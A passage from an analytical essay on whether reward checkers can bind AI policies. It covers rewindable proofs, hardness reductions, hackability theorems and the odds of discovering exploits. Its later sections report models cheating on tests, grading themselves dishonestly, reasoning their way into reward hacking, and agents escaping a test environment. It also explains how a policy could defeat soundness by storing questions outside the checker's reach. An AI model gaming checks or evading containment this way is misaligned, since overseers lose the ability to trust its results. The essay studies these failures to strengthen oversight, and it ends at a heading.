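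The rest of the protocol is similar to the hash-based one. The policy encodes its record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two valid records differ in many places. The checker can then detect a false record by reading a few symbols. It also asks the oracle randomly chosen questions. The protocol doesn't use cryptography and has statistical soundness.

Guan and colleagues show that a single run of the protocol has a soundness error of at most 1/3. The checker restores the policy to its initial state before each new run, so 26 runs reduce the error to less than one in a trillion. After the checker processes a description of the computation once in advance, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and only slightly on the size of the computation. The policy's extra work grows in proportion to the computation. The computation needs to be robust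 only for the given input, whereas *How to Avoid Debate* requires robustness for every input.

Guan and colleagues show that two provers that can't communicate can simulate a rewindable proof, but with a much larger soundness error. If the original protocol makes 100 queries and almost never accepts a false claim, the two-prover version can accept one 99% of the time.

Restoring a saved state works only if it erases everything the policy learned from earlier questions. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover has storage that the checker doesn't restore. A policy in a coding environment might write the first question to a file, or send it to a server through one of its tools, and read it back when answering the second. The developer would have to restore the whole environment and cut off outside connections. Training updates between complete proofs don't affect soundness,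 because the checker draws new random questions for each proof and the bound holds for every policy.

### Checking 67 million votes with 80 questions

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. Their judge guesses a digit from six pixels and has the same design as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. For each image, the researchers chose many random sets of six pixels, called views. The computation runs the judge on every view and outputs "yes" if more than half of its guesses match a proposed digit.

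They ran the protocol once on each of 50 images at sizes from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views, though a few images had too few distinct views for the largest sizes. The computation could typically tolerate wrong answers for 30% to 32% of the views. At every size, the checker asked the judge a median of between 74 and 80 questions. At the largest size, this was about 840,000 times fewer than the full computation would need.

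The calculation is simple. If the computation tolerates 31% errors, a policy needs more than 31% false answers in its record to get a wrong output accepted. The chance that 76 random checks miss all of them is at most

(1 − 0.31)⁷⁶ ≈ 2^−40,

or less than one in a trillion.

The savings in computing time were less impressive. With 256 views, the checker took about 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly. It became faster than direct computation only at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took 12% of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation, or 0.9 seconds at the largest size.

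This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had computed the judge's guesses in advance, so each one took only a table lookup. If each question took a person one minute, 67 million questions would take about 128 years, and 80 would take 80 minutes.

In another experiment, Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, an existing proof system, to restore saved states instead of using hash-based commitments. This rewindable version generated proofs about twice as fast, partly because it aimed for 40-bit instead of 128-bit security. A cheating prover can retry offline against Flock as often as it likes, but gets only one attempt per run of the rewindable version.

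Guan and colleagues present the digit experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They chose images whose 256-view votes were at least moderately robust, picked the views at random rather than adversarially, and did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover. Copying a large model's state takes time, and the protocol restores it before every query. They also point out that the checker could have estimated these majority votes without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

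Even then, a developer who controls the computer may have a simpler option. The policy could write all its answers to a file that it can't change afterwards. A trusted program could run the computation on those answers, and the checker could ask people a random sample of the questions. The same calculation about missed errors applies. In the digit experiment, running the computation directly took a small fraction of the time needed to generate the proof, and a company training a model pays for both. The full protocol seems worthwhile mainly when the checker lacks the resources to run the computation even once. An outside auditor might be in this position, but an auditor who doesn't control the computer would need a hash-based version.

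### Applying the protocols to human judgement

Robustness is a demanding condition. *How to Avoid Debate* begins with the example of a policy that writes a long legal contract, in which a person would normally have to check every passage. If one of 300 passages is bad, changing the judgement on that passage changes the verdict on the whole contract, as in the million-question example.

The paper suggests making tasks more robust through redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, but that doesn't help much here. With five reviewers per passage, there are 1,500 answers. Three false ones can hide the bad passage, so the computation tolerates only two errors. That makes ε equal to 2/1,500, and the protocol requires 2/ε = 1,500 questions, as many as there are answers. With many more reviewers per passage, the number of questions levels off at about 1,200. Asking one person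 about each passage would take only 300 questions.

Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion depends on the overall weight of many judgements, as in the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate needs. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic tasks are robust enough and whether redundancy can make other tasks robust.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a way to do without robustness. The oracle signs every answer digitally, so the policy can't invent or alter an answer without breaking the signature scheme. This works for any computation with an oracle, provided that collisions are hard to find and the signer is honest. But the signer has to supply every answer. If a task needs a million human judgements, people must make and sign all of them, so the method reduces the checker's work but not theirs. It seems better suited to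 answers that come from databases and laboratory instruments.

People can also be wrong. As Zhang and colleagues point out, these protocols treat human judgements as the definition of the correct answer. The random checks show whether the policy reported those judgements accurately, but not whether the judgements are true.

Majority voting reduces mistakes that people make independently. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the majority misses it about 6% of the time. But if the same misleading graph fools all five, voting doesn't correct the mistake. The policy can then report every judgement truthfully, pass every check and still earn reward for a bad answer. Training would favour such answers, because they earn reward with no risk of failing a check.

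Human inconsistency can also make honest policies fail. In both papers, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the checker rejects the whole proof if a single answer doesn't match. An honest policy that predicts people's answers with 99% accuracy would pass 76 independent checks only 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for human reviewers, where each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true one another chance to fail. The checker could allow a few mismatches and still catch a record with 31% false answers, which would produce about 24 mismatches in 76 checks, but neither protocol includes such a rule.

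All of these protocols also require someone to write the task as a computation first. The checker needs a description of which questions the computation involves and how the answers determine the result, even if there are too many questions for it to ask. Nobody knows how to describe some tasks this way, and the conclusion of *How to Avoid Debate* lists them as an open problem. Letting the policy write the list of questions wouldn't solve this, because the policy could leave out the questions whose answers would count against it, and every check would still pass.

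## The case that open-ended tasks have no hard problem to rest on

Exact checks, debates and interactive proofs all need a description of success. Sceptics point out that much of the work people want from AI, such as good research or sound strategy, has no such description. They add that producing a misleading answer to such a task usually takes some skill at persuasion but no difficult computation, so a hardness assumption would not prevent it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, raises part of this objection against debate, noting that the methods of interactive proofs apply to mathematically precise problems.

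### Trying to write the reduction

Rabin's proof that forging a signature is as hard as factoring had three ingredients. A proof that a reward checker binds a policy through hardness would need the same three:

1. An exact winning condition, which settles for every answer whether the policy has cheated successfully.
2. A problem that nobody knows how to solve in feasible time on typical instances.
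3. A procedure that turns every successful cheat into a solution of that problem.

Suppose the task is to write a correct and useful research report on whether a city's new bus lanes shortened journeys. The checker is a small model that reads the report, looks up a few references and accepts or rejects it. The policy compares journey times from last November with times from this July, when the schools are closed and the roads are quiet. The report's figures are all accurate, and the checker accepts its conclusion that the lanes cut journey times by 12%, even though most of the drop came from the school holidays.

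The winning condition is already difficult to define. A program can confirm that the averages follow from the data, but nobody has an exact test for whether a report considered the explanations that mattered or would help the city council. We could define a good report as one that five transport researchers would approve after a month of study. This makes the researchers' blind spots part of the task's intent, but it gives a yes or no for every report, so we will accept it. For the hard problem, we can use factoring.

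The attempt fails at the conversion. In Rabin's proof, the number given to the forger comes from a secret we chose, which is why the forger's answer can reveal a factor. To copy this, we would have to hide a number N in the task so that any misleading report about bus lanes revealed a factor of N. The July comparison has no connection with N, so nobody could extract a factor from it.

A cleverer proof wouldn't help. Suppose someone found a fast procedure for turning every accepted wrong report into a factor of N. A consultant can write the July report in an afternoon, so the consultant and the procedure together could factor N soon afterwards. If factoring is hard, no such procedure exists. The same reasoning applies to every hard problem, so even one fast way of cheating that works on a reasonable share of tasks rules out a reduction for that checker.

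The designer could add a hard problem artificially, for example by requiring the factors of a new number with every report. This would make good and bad reports equally hard to submit, so it wouldn't favour the good ones. Digitally signed sensor readings would stop the policy from inventing data, but the July report would still pass because its readings are genuine.

Hardness can also help the attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content can be computationally infeasible.

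A better checker would accept only comparisons of the same month in both years. That would stop the July trick, but a policy could still choose a misleading set of streets, or ignore a fuel price rise that kept cars off the road. To construct a reduction, the designer would have to account for every such trick, and nobody has a complete list.

This doesn't prove that every checker of research reports is easy to fool. Everyday fingerprint functions have no reduction to a well-studied problem either, and cryptographers trust them because years of attacks have failed. A report checker could in principle become trusted in the same way, but it would start from a much worse position. People have long known how to write persuasive wrong reports, and experiments already show weak judges accepting bad work.

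### Whether checking is easier than writing

Some optimism about weak checkers comes from the belief that verifying work is, in general, easier than producing it. John Wentworth disputes that belief in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks it comes from familiarity with P versus NP, which concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if P ≠ NP, an arbitrary task need not have easily checked solutions.

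His example is the task of writing a program that halts, that is, eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Someone could submit a program that goes through all possible Lean proofs in order and stops when it finds a proof that P ≠ NP. To decide whether this program halts, the checker would have to determine whether such a proof exists.

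Commenters objected that the example gives the checker a harder job than the writer, who needs only one program and can pick a simple one. The checker has to handle every program, although checking that the "hello" program alone halts is easy. One reply in the thread was that a checker does have this harder job when an adversary chooses what to submit. That seems right for reward checking, since training tends to find the answers that the checker handles worst.

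Another commenter argued that checking can never be harder than finding if we may choose the method of checking. If an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists, the checker can run that algorithm. This is correct, but the checker then needs as much computing power as the policy, which a weak checker doesn't have.

The optimists in the thread relied more on everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. A sceptic replied that reviewing takes less work only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The optimists answered that people can safely delegate work if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

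Whether a meaningful chance is enough depends on the rewards. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fraudulent reports, and honest work on a hard question succeeds 5% of the time. If an accepted report earns 1 and everything else earns 0, fraud earns 0.10 on average and honest work earns 0.05, so training favours fraud. If the developer subtracts 0.1 for each detected fraud, the average for fraud falls to

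0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.01,

and honest work pays better. Partial detection can therefore deter cheating, as long as the checker can tell fraud from honest failure. But the 90% is an average over the kinds of fraud that the developer has seen. If the policy discovers a kind that the checker misses half the time, fraud earns 0.45.

It also matters whether the checker has to confirm that there is a flaw or that there are none. A security hole may take months to find, but a programmer can usually confirm it quickly once someone points it out. Evidence that a program has no holes is rarely as short. Complexity theorists make a similar distinction between NP, where "yes" answers have short certificates, and *co-NP*, where "no" answers do. For the question "does this report contain a serious flaw?", a critic can often supply a certificate for "yes", but the checker should give the reward only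 when the answer is "no". One commenter asked how fixing each reported problem and then asking for the next could ever show that none remained. In a debate, a capable critic's failure to find a flaw is some evidence that there is none, although obfuscated arguments weaken that evidence.

Cryptographers face the same difficulty in judging ciphers. To judge AES, which protects much of the internet's traffic, they first had to learn which attacks to look for, such as differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes to a message spread through the cipher. This took many researchers decades, and was probably far more work than designing AES once the attacks were known. They still have no proof that AES is secure. An expert today may well need less time to assess a new cipher than its inventor needed to design it, and much less to confirm an attack that someone else has found, but the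 expert draws on those decades of work. A reward checker for open-ended research would have to reach a verdict within minutes, in fields where nobody has compiled a comparable list of attacks.

### What it costs to refuse whatever is hard to follow

Another reply in Wentworth's thread seems to remove the difficulty by requiring the writer to supply a proof that the program halts. The checker sends back any program whose proof is too hard to follow, so it never has to judge an obscure program.

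Sometimes this has almost no downside. Suppose the task is to produce a large number with exactly two prime factors. A weak checker would struggle to confirm this from the number alone, but the policy already has the primes and can output them as a certificate. In another example from the thread, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler format that allows bold text and links. Visitors lose little, since most of them only wanted those features.

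Suppose the checker reads proofs that programs halt, and rejects any proof longer than a limit that a computer can calculate from the program's length. Some halting programs must then have no acceptable proof. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any program halts by trying every proof up to the limit, and no algorithm can do that.

Research reports are harder to assess, because good research often depends on judgements that its author can't fully explain. If developers reject reports that rely on such judgements, they can partly compensate by having the policy write more drafts. This works only if they reject a larger share of the bad drafts than of the good ones. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 drafts, half of them good.

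| Checker | Good reports accepted | Bad reports accepted | Share of accepted reports that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever seems convincing | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Refuses what it can't follow, when most bad reports are obscure | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Refuses what it can't follow, when many bad reports are clear | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The strict checker is an improvement when most bad reports are obscure, and generating twenty times as many drafts would restore the number of good reports. But if many bad reports are clear, the developer loses 95% of the good reports and ends up with a worse selection.

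The July report is clear. The checker can follow every sentence and confirm every figure, but the report's fault is what it leaves out. A Lean proof establishes its theorem if every step is valid, whereas a report can mislead even when every step is valid, so a rule against obscurity can't make the checker safe. The rule also doesn't help with questions where every good answer depends on judgement that is hard to explain, because extra drafts won't produce a good answer that the checker accepts.

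### Counting the answers that look good

Another sceptical argument is that very few convincing answers are likely to be correct. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a reviewer that they contain a good research plan, but only some of those plans would work. Correctness is a complicated extra condition, and among so many documents, each such condition usually cuts the number by an enormous factor. If, for example, 2³⁰⁰ documents are convincing and 2²⁰⁰ of those are also correct, a convincing document chosen at random is correct with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Choosing the most convincing documents doesn't solve this, because it still doesn't select for correctness.

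The usual reply to the counting argument is that nobody chooses documents at random, so what matters is how the author arrives at one. The same count applies to plans written by people, yet we don't conclude that nearly every convincing plan from a competent researcher is wrong. Sceptics answer that human authors make honest mistakes but seldom search for plans that look right and are wrong, whereas training rewards a policy for whatever convinces the reviewer. The distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how training searches rather than on the count.

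The number of wrong outputs that would pass a check doesn't determine how hard they are to find. For example, of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bytes, about 2⁷⁷⁴⁴ wrong ones share the 256-bit fingerprint of the right one, but their number doesn't help a policy find any of them. A wrong file's fingerprint can't be used to work out how to get closer to a match. A reviewer's scores for research reports are more useful to a policy, because a slightly more persuasive draft tends to get a slightly higher score. Training can follow those scores step by step towards a report that is convincing and wrong.

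### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

The best-known theorem on the sceptics' side covers all imperfect rewards, whatever the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what training uses. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

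J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards avoid this only if one of them is constant, and so ranks no policy above another, or both rank all policies identically.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the proxy is unhackable. Increasing the proxy reward adds at least one point to the true reward, and the robot can lose at most one point by not cleaning the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

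Now suppose the robot chooses at random which rooms to clean. At first it cleans each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5 and an average proxy reward of 1.0. A training step then raises its chance of cleaning the attic to 60% and lowers its chance of cleaning the kitchen to 30%. The average proxy reward rises to 1.1, while the average true reward falls to 1.4.

The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's average reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy earns it, with later steps counting less. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Each reward then rises fastest in one direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Ignoring policies with low proxy reward doesn't help, because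 small steps in every direction remain possible among the nearly optimal ones.

With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists, though the designer's own proxy may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the points for the policies must not all lie on one line, which was missing from the original statement of that result. It also derives the theorem about stochastic policies from a wider theory that covers errors in a simulated environment. A simulator is exploitable if it reverses the real order of two policies, and such exploitability is also essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large.

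These theorems don't undermine exact checks, such as a checker that accepts exactly the right Sudoku grids, because the two rewards then agree. The theorems also leave out the computation needed to find a policy, which is central to the definition of binding. For example, a reward based on fingerprints is hackable in this sense because some policy outputs a wrong file with the right fingerprint, even though nobody can feasibly find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts cases where a policy with low proxy reward does something very good, though they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. So the theorems show that bad policies with higher proxy reward exist, but they don't establish whether a policy with budget t can reach one.

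The definition also treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a catastrophic one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and proposes a threshold, which is the true reward of some reference policy. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy reward falls below that threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method, which corrects a proxy using feedback, rules out hacking in this weaker sense. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is already good, but it still allows a policy to earn reward for misleading reports as long as its average true reward doesn't fall below the threshold.

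### Missing information about the intended reward

The feedback in that method gives the checker information about the task-setter's wishes that computation can't supply. In an open-ended task, the checker may not know what the task-setter would want in a case that nobody has considered. A hardness assumption limits what the policy can compute, but it doesn't provide that information.

Suppose people who commission research reports differ on 30 yes-or-no points, such as whether a report may rely on unpublished data or must discuss costs. There are then 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible intentions. When a person labels a report as good or bad, the label carries at most one bit of information. The checker therefore needs at least 30 labels to identify the intention with certainty, even with unlimited computing power. Real intentions involve many more points, and some of those points matter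 only in situations that first arise during training.

Training a model as the checker and improving it alongside the policy doesn't remove this shortage. The policy can get as many scores from the checker as the developer's computers allow, but the checker learns what people want from a much smaller supply of human judgements. When the policy produces something ambiguous, the two models can't determine on their own whether it is acceptable. A stronger policy also explores more unusual answers, so it reaches more cases that the human judgements don't cover.

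A developer could make the checker account for uncertainty about which intention is right. Suppose it gives one intention a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. A risky plan is worth 10 under the likelier intention and −200 under the other, while a cautious plan is worth 8 under both. If the checker scores plans by the likelier intention alone, it rewards the risky plan. If it averages over both, the risky plan scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and the cautious plan wins. The checker could also refer a plan to a person whenever its scores under the two intentions differ widely. But someone must still supply the list of possible intentions and their probabilities, and if the true intention isn't on the list, averaging doesn't guard against plans that violate it.

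The shortage may be less severe than this suggests. Language models learn a lot about what people want from the text they train on, so a few labels might be enough to pick out the right intention. Many known exploits also involve no subtle question of intent. Any programmer who read the patch that refuses only two arguments would call it wrong, but the test suite didn't include that knowledge. Developers can probably remove many current exploits by giving the checker this kind of knowledge. The argument from missing information is stronger for a policy that keeps finding new kinds of answer after the obvious exploits are gone.

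### How much communication agreement requires

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) tries to measure how much information people and AI systems would have to exchange to reach approximate agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a value to each of a task's D possible states. The agents begin with different beliefs and send each other messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective's average value differ by at most ε.

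Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so no hardness assumption could change it.

Taken alone, this bound is modest. Ignoring the constant factor, it is about a million bits for 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε around one in a thousand, which is less data than a typical photograph. The bound becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state needs its own. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a small set of objectives rather than try to encode all human values.

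The number of states is a more serious obstacle. For a natural class of methods, in which each message changes the agents' beliefs only gradually, the bound rises to the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. No group of people could exchange that many messages.

Another result concerns agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling. If two such agents' beliefs differ only about a case that comes up once in a million samples, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the difference. For rarer cases, the number of samples can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and recommends concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes would do the most harm.

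For reward checking, the bounds don't support a conclusion that strong. They describe the worst case, with objectives and beliefs chosen to make agreement difficult, whereas real preferences have patterns that let people generalise from a few examples. They also concern agreement across all states, while a checker has to judge only the answers it receives. Cases that the checker almost never samples are just as rare for a policy that explores at random, so the policy gains an advantage only if it can steer towards them. The bounds don't account for how hard that steering would be.

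## Whether exploits that are hard to find stop a stronger policy

Most reward checkers have no proof behind them and incomplete information about what the task-setter wants, but developers still train policies with them. The practical defence is that an environment is safe enough if its remaining exploits are obscure. Binding is a claim about every policy within a budget, but a developer trains only one, and it can't use an exploit it never comes across.

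The best argument for this view comes from how reinforcement learning works. In a common method, the policy makes several attempts at the same task. The training algorithm then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

r − b,

where r is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward of the group. Only attempts that the policy actually makes enter the calculation. An exploit might earn full reward, but if no episode contains it, training never reinforces it.

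Some exploits get little reinforcement even after the policy finds them. If honest work earns a reward of 1 on 99% of attempts, b is about 0.99, and a successful exploit gets a reinforcement of only 0.01. On a task where honest work succeeds 1% of the time, the reinforcement is 0.99. An obscure exploit is therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy can't yet do, which developers need in order to teach it anything new.

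### The odds of discovery

Suppose each episode finds a particular exploit with probability p, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The chance that the policy finds it at least once in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and training lasts a million episodes, the chance is 63%. It is about 10% for 100,000 episodes and 95% for three million. The chance stays below 1% over a million episodes only if p is below about one in 100 million.

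The chances of finding separate exploits add up. If there are a hundred unrelated exploits, and the policy has a one in 100 million chance of finding each one in a given episode, it has about a one in a million chance of finding at least one per episode. Over a million episodes, that chance is again 63%.

Developers usually spread training over many environments, which makes the policy less likely to find any given exploit. If there are 10,000 environments, each with 1,000 episodes and its own exploit that the policy finds with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per episode, the policy has only a 0.1% chance of finding any given exploit but will find about ten in total. Ten false acceptances in ten million episodes would do little harm if each exploit worked only in its own environment, but they matter much more if the policy learns something from them that works elsewhere.

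The developer also has to estimate p. If n attempts all fail to find an exploit, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in 100 million would take 300 million failed attempts, or 300 times as many episodes as the training run. The developer could use fewer attempts by telling a model to look for exploits. That model should find them far more often than a policy that is trying to do the task, so its failures are stronger evidence that p is low, but nobody knows how much stronger.

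### Why the odds rise during training

Each success makes the exploit more likely, so p doesn't stay constant as the formula assumes. Suppose p starts at one in a million and each success doubles it. The first success takes a million episodes on average, the second another 500,000, the third another 250,000, and so on. After about two million episodes, the policy cheats almost every time. If each success raises p by only 10%, this takes about 11 million episodes.

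The doubling example also shows why a developer might notice the exploit too late. The first ten successes take nearly all of the two million episodes and raise p to about one in a thousand. The next ten doublings take only about 2,000 episodes. Real training is less regular, and other updates may wipe out the effect of a single rare success. But a developer who inspects a small sample of episodes could easily see nothing wrong until the exploit is common.

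Models sometimes find an exploit by chance and then rapidly increase their use of it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that trained language models on four games with deliberate loopholes. In one game, the models graded their own answers and faced only occasional audits. They graded dishonestly by chance, earned reward for it, and then did it more and more. In a game about summarising text, the flawed measure of quality favoured cheating from the start, so the models didn't need to discover an obscure exploit.

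Agents can also learn exploits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated when the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, and 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer's rejection of the cheat reduced the effect but did not remove it, and 34% of agents still cheated.

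These agents learned from a shared record instead of through training, so Vaid's figures don't measure how fast p rises in reinforcement learning. The figures are directly relevant to environments where many copies of a policy work together and can read one another's attempts, because one copy's discovery can reach the others before the training algorithm updates the policy.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. IBM Research reports a similar effect from training. Models that had learned one exploit often succeeded at others or discovered them sooner, and a "student" model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more.

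Transfer is uneven, however. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

This suggests splitting the chance of discovery into two parts:

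p = a × f,

where a is the chance that the policy looks for an exploit, and f is the chance that it finds one if it looks. The two models had about the same f but very different values of a. Obscurity lowers only f. Training can raise both.

A more capable policy also starts with a higher chance of finding an exploit on each attempt. Suppose an exploit requires five unusual choices in a row. A policy that picks each at random from 20 options gets all five right about once in three million attempts. In the same environment, a policy that understands how the checker works and gets each choice right half the time succeeds about once in 32 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often.

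The history of exploits fits this pattern. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, reports that earlier systems mostly found exploits through random exploration, often after long training. More recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose to cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). A developer who measures p before training will therefore probably underestimate it for the trained policy.

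### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers stopped relying on obscurity long ago. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

Many people handle a cipher's design, so it is likely to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Users can replace a key in seconds, and they know how much protection it gives, because an attacker who guesses a random 128-bit key needs about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for an undiscovered bug.

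For a reward checker, the principle means assuming that the policy has read the checker's code and knows everything except its fresh random numbers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested checkers with and without this assumption. They first moved each checker into a separate sandbox that the policy couldn't modify. A weaker model then searched for exploits, another copy of it repaired the checker, and the two repeated this for up to 15 rounds. The researchers accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh model could still solve the task.

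They then told stronger models to attack the repaired checkers, with three attempts per task. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 earned the reward by cheating.

| Environments | Before repair, code hidden | After repair, code hidden | After repair, code shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 command-line tasks) | 69.9% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks on speeding up programs) | 93.1% | 0.0% | 81.1% |
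| SETA (155 automatically generated tasks) | 90.1% | 35.1% | 74.2% |

The KernelBench checkers look perfect when their code is hidden from the attacker, but the same attacker succeeds four times out of five when it can see the code. Almost all of their protection against this attacker therefore depended on it not knowing how they worked.

Even the 0.0% success rate is based on 159 attempts, so the true average could be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). If it were one in a thousand, a policy that kept looking would have a 95% chance of finding an exploit within 3,000 episodes.

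A policy in training normally can't read its checker's code, so the right-hand column overstates its chances at first. But the scores it receives leak information about the checker, just as they do about hidden tests. If the checker is public, the policy may already have seen the code in the text it was trained on.

One result from the same experiments supports the practical view. Zeng and colleagues gave some attackers a collection of publicly known exploits for these environments, but not the code. After the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 5.2% of its Terminal Bench attempts with the collection and 12.1% without it. The old exploits no longer worked and probably distracted the attacker. Developers can therefore recover some protection by changing an environment after its weaknesses become known.

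Kerckhoffs's principle is also useful for testing checkers. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the weaker model searching for exploits, the model missed many. Opus 5 later succeeded in 91.2% of its Terminal Bench attempts with the code shown, compared with 63.1% when it was hidden. Developers who plan to hide a checker from the policy should still show it to the models that test it.

### What a failed search is worth

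The evidence that an undiscovered bug is hard to find is very different from the evidence that factoring is hard, though people sometimes treat a bug nobody has found as a problem nobody can solve. Decades of attempts at factoring have shown researchers which methods work and how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the number. But there may have been no serious attempts to find the bug.

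Someone who finds an exploit can also reuse it with almost no effort, as can anyone who learns about it, whereas someone who factors one large number with a large computation has to start again on the next. Factoring records give some warning of progress, but an attacker can fail a thousand times to find a bug and succeed on the next attempt.

Searches so far suggest that many checkers seemed safe only because few people had attacked them. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes more than 40,000 attempts to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, about 21 per task, which revealed 331 exploitable environments. Zeng and colleagues add that a single task often had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one could leave others open.

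Could a much heavier search by strong models make an undiscovered bug more like an unsolved problem? Searching for bugs and then repairing them clearly helps. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to audit ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On four of the benchmarks, repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

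Deciding when to stop repairing the checker is difficult. With the checker's code shown, Opus 5's success rate on Terminal Bench was 96.1% after the move to a sandbox and before any repairs. It fell to 76.8% after two rounds of repairs, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Each of the first two rounds lowered the rate by nearly ten percentage points, while each of the last five lowered it by less than one. Opus 5's results show that many exploits remained and that the weaker model was no longer finding them. With only the weaker model's results, the slowdown could look like a sign that few exploits were left.

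*MiMo-V2.6* stopped at a similar point, when its hack agent found no more exploits. It would have been sensible to bring in a stronger attacker then.

Each repair also produces a new version of the checker, which has no record of surviving attacks. Factoring, by contrast, has stayed the same problem while generations of researchers have worked on it, so their failures accumulate as evidence that it is hard. A repair may also introduce a new bug or make the checker reject good work. When Zeng and colleagues left out the tests that each repair had to pass, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

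A long failed search could still become strong evidence if the attackers had the checker's code and were at least as capable as the policy will be when training ends. The checker would also have to stay fixed, and many groups would have to use it and publish their failed attacks along with the effort they spent. Lean's kernel comes closest to meeting these conditions, but AI found new bugs in it in 2026.

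The condition about ability is the hardest to meet, because the policy being trained may be the developer's most capable model. Developers could use intermediate versions of the policy as attackers and repeat the search as it improves. This would keep the gap between attacker and policy small, though training could still widen it between searches. A search that finds no exploits would be good evidence about the next stretch of training but much weaker evidence about a later, more capable model.

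### How often models cheat

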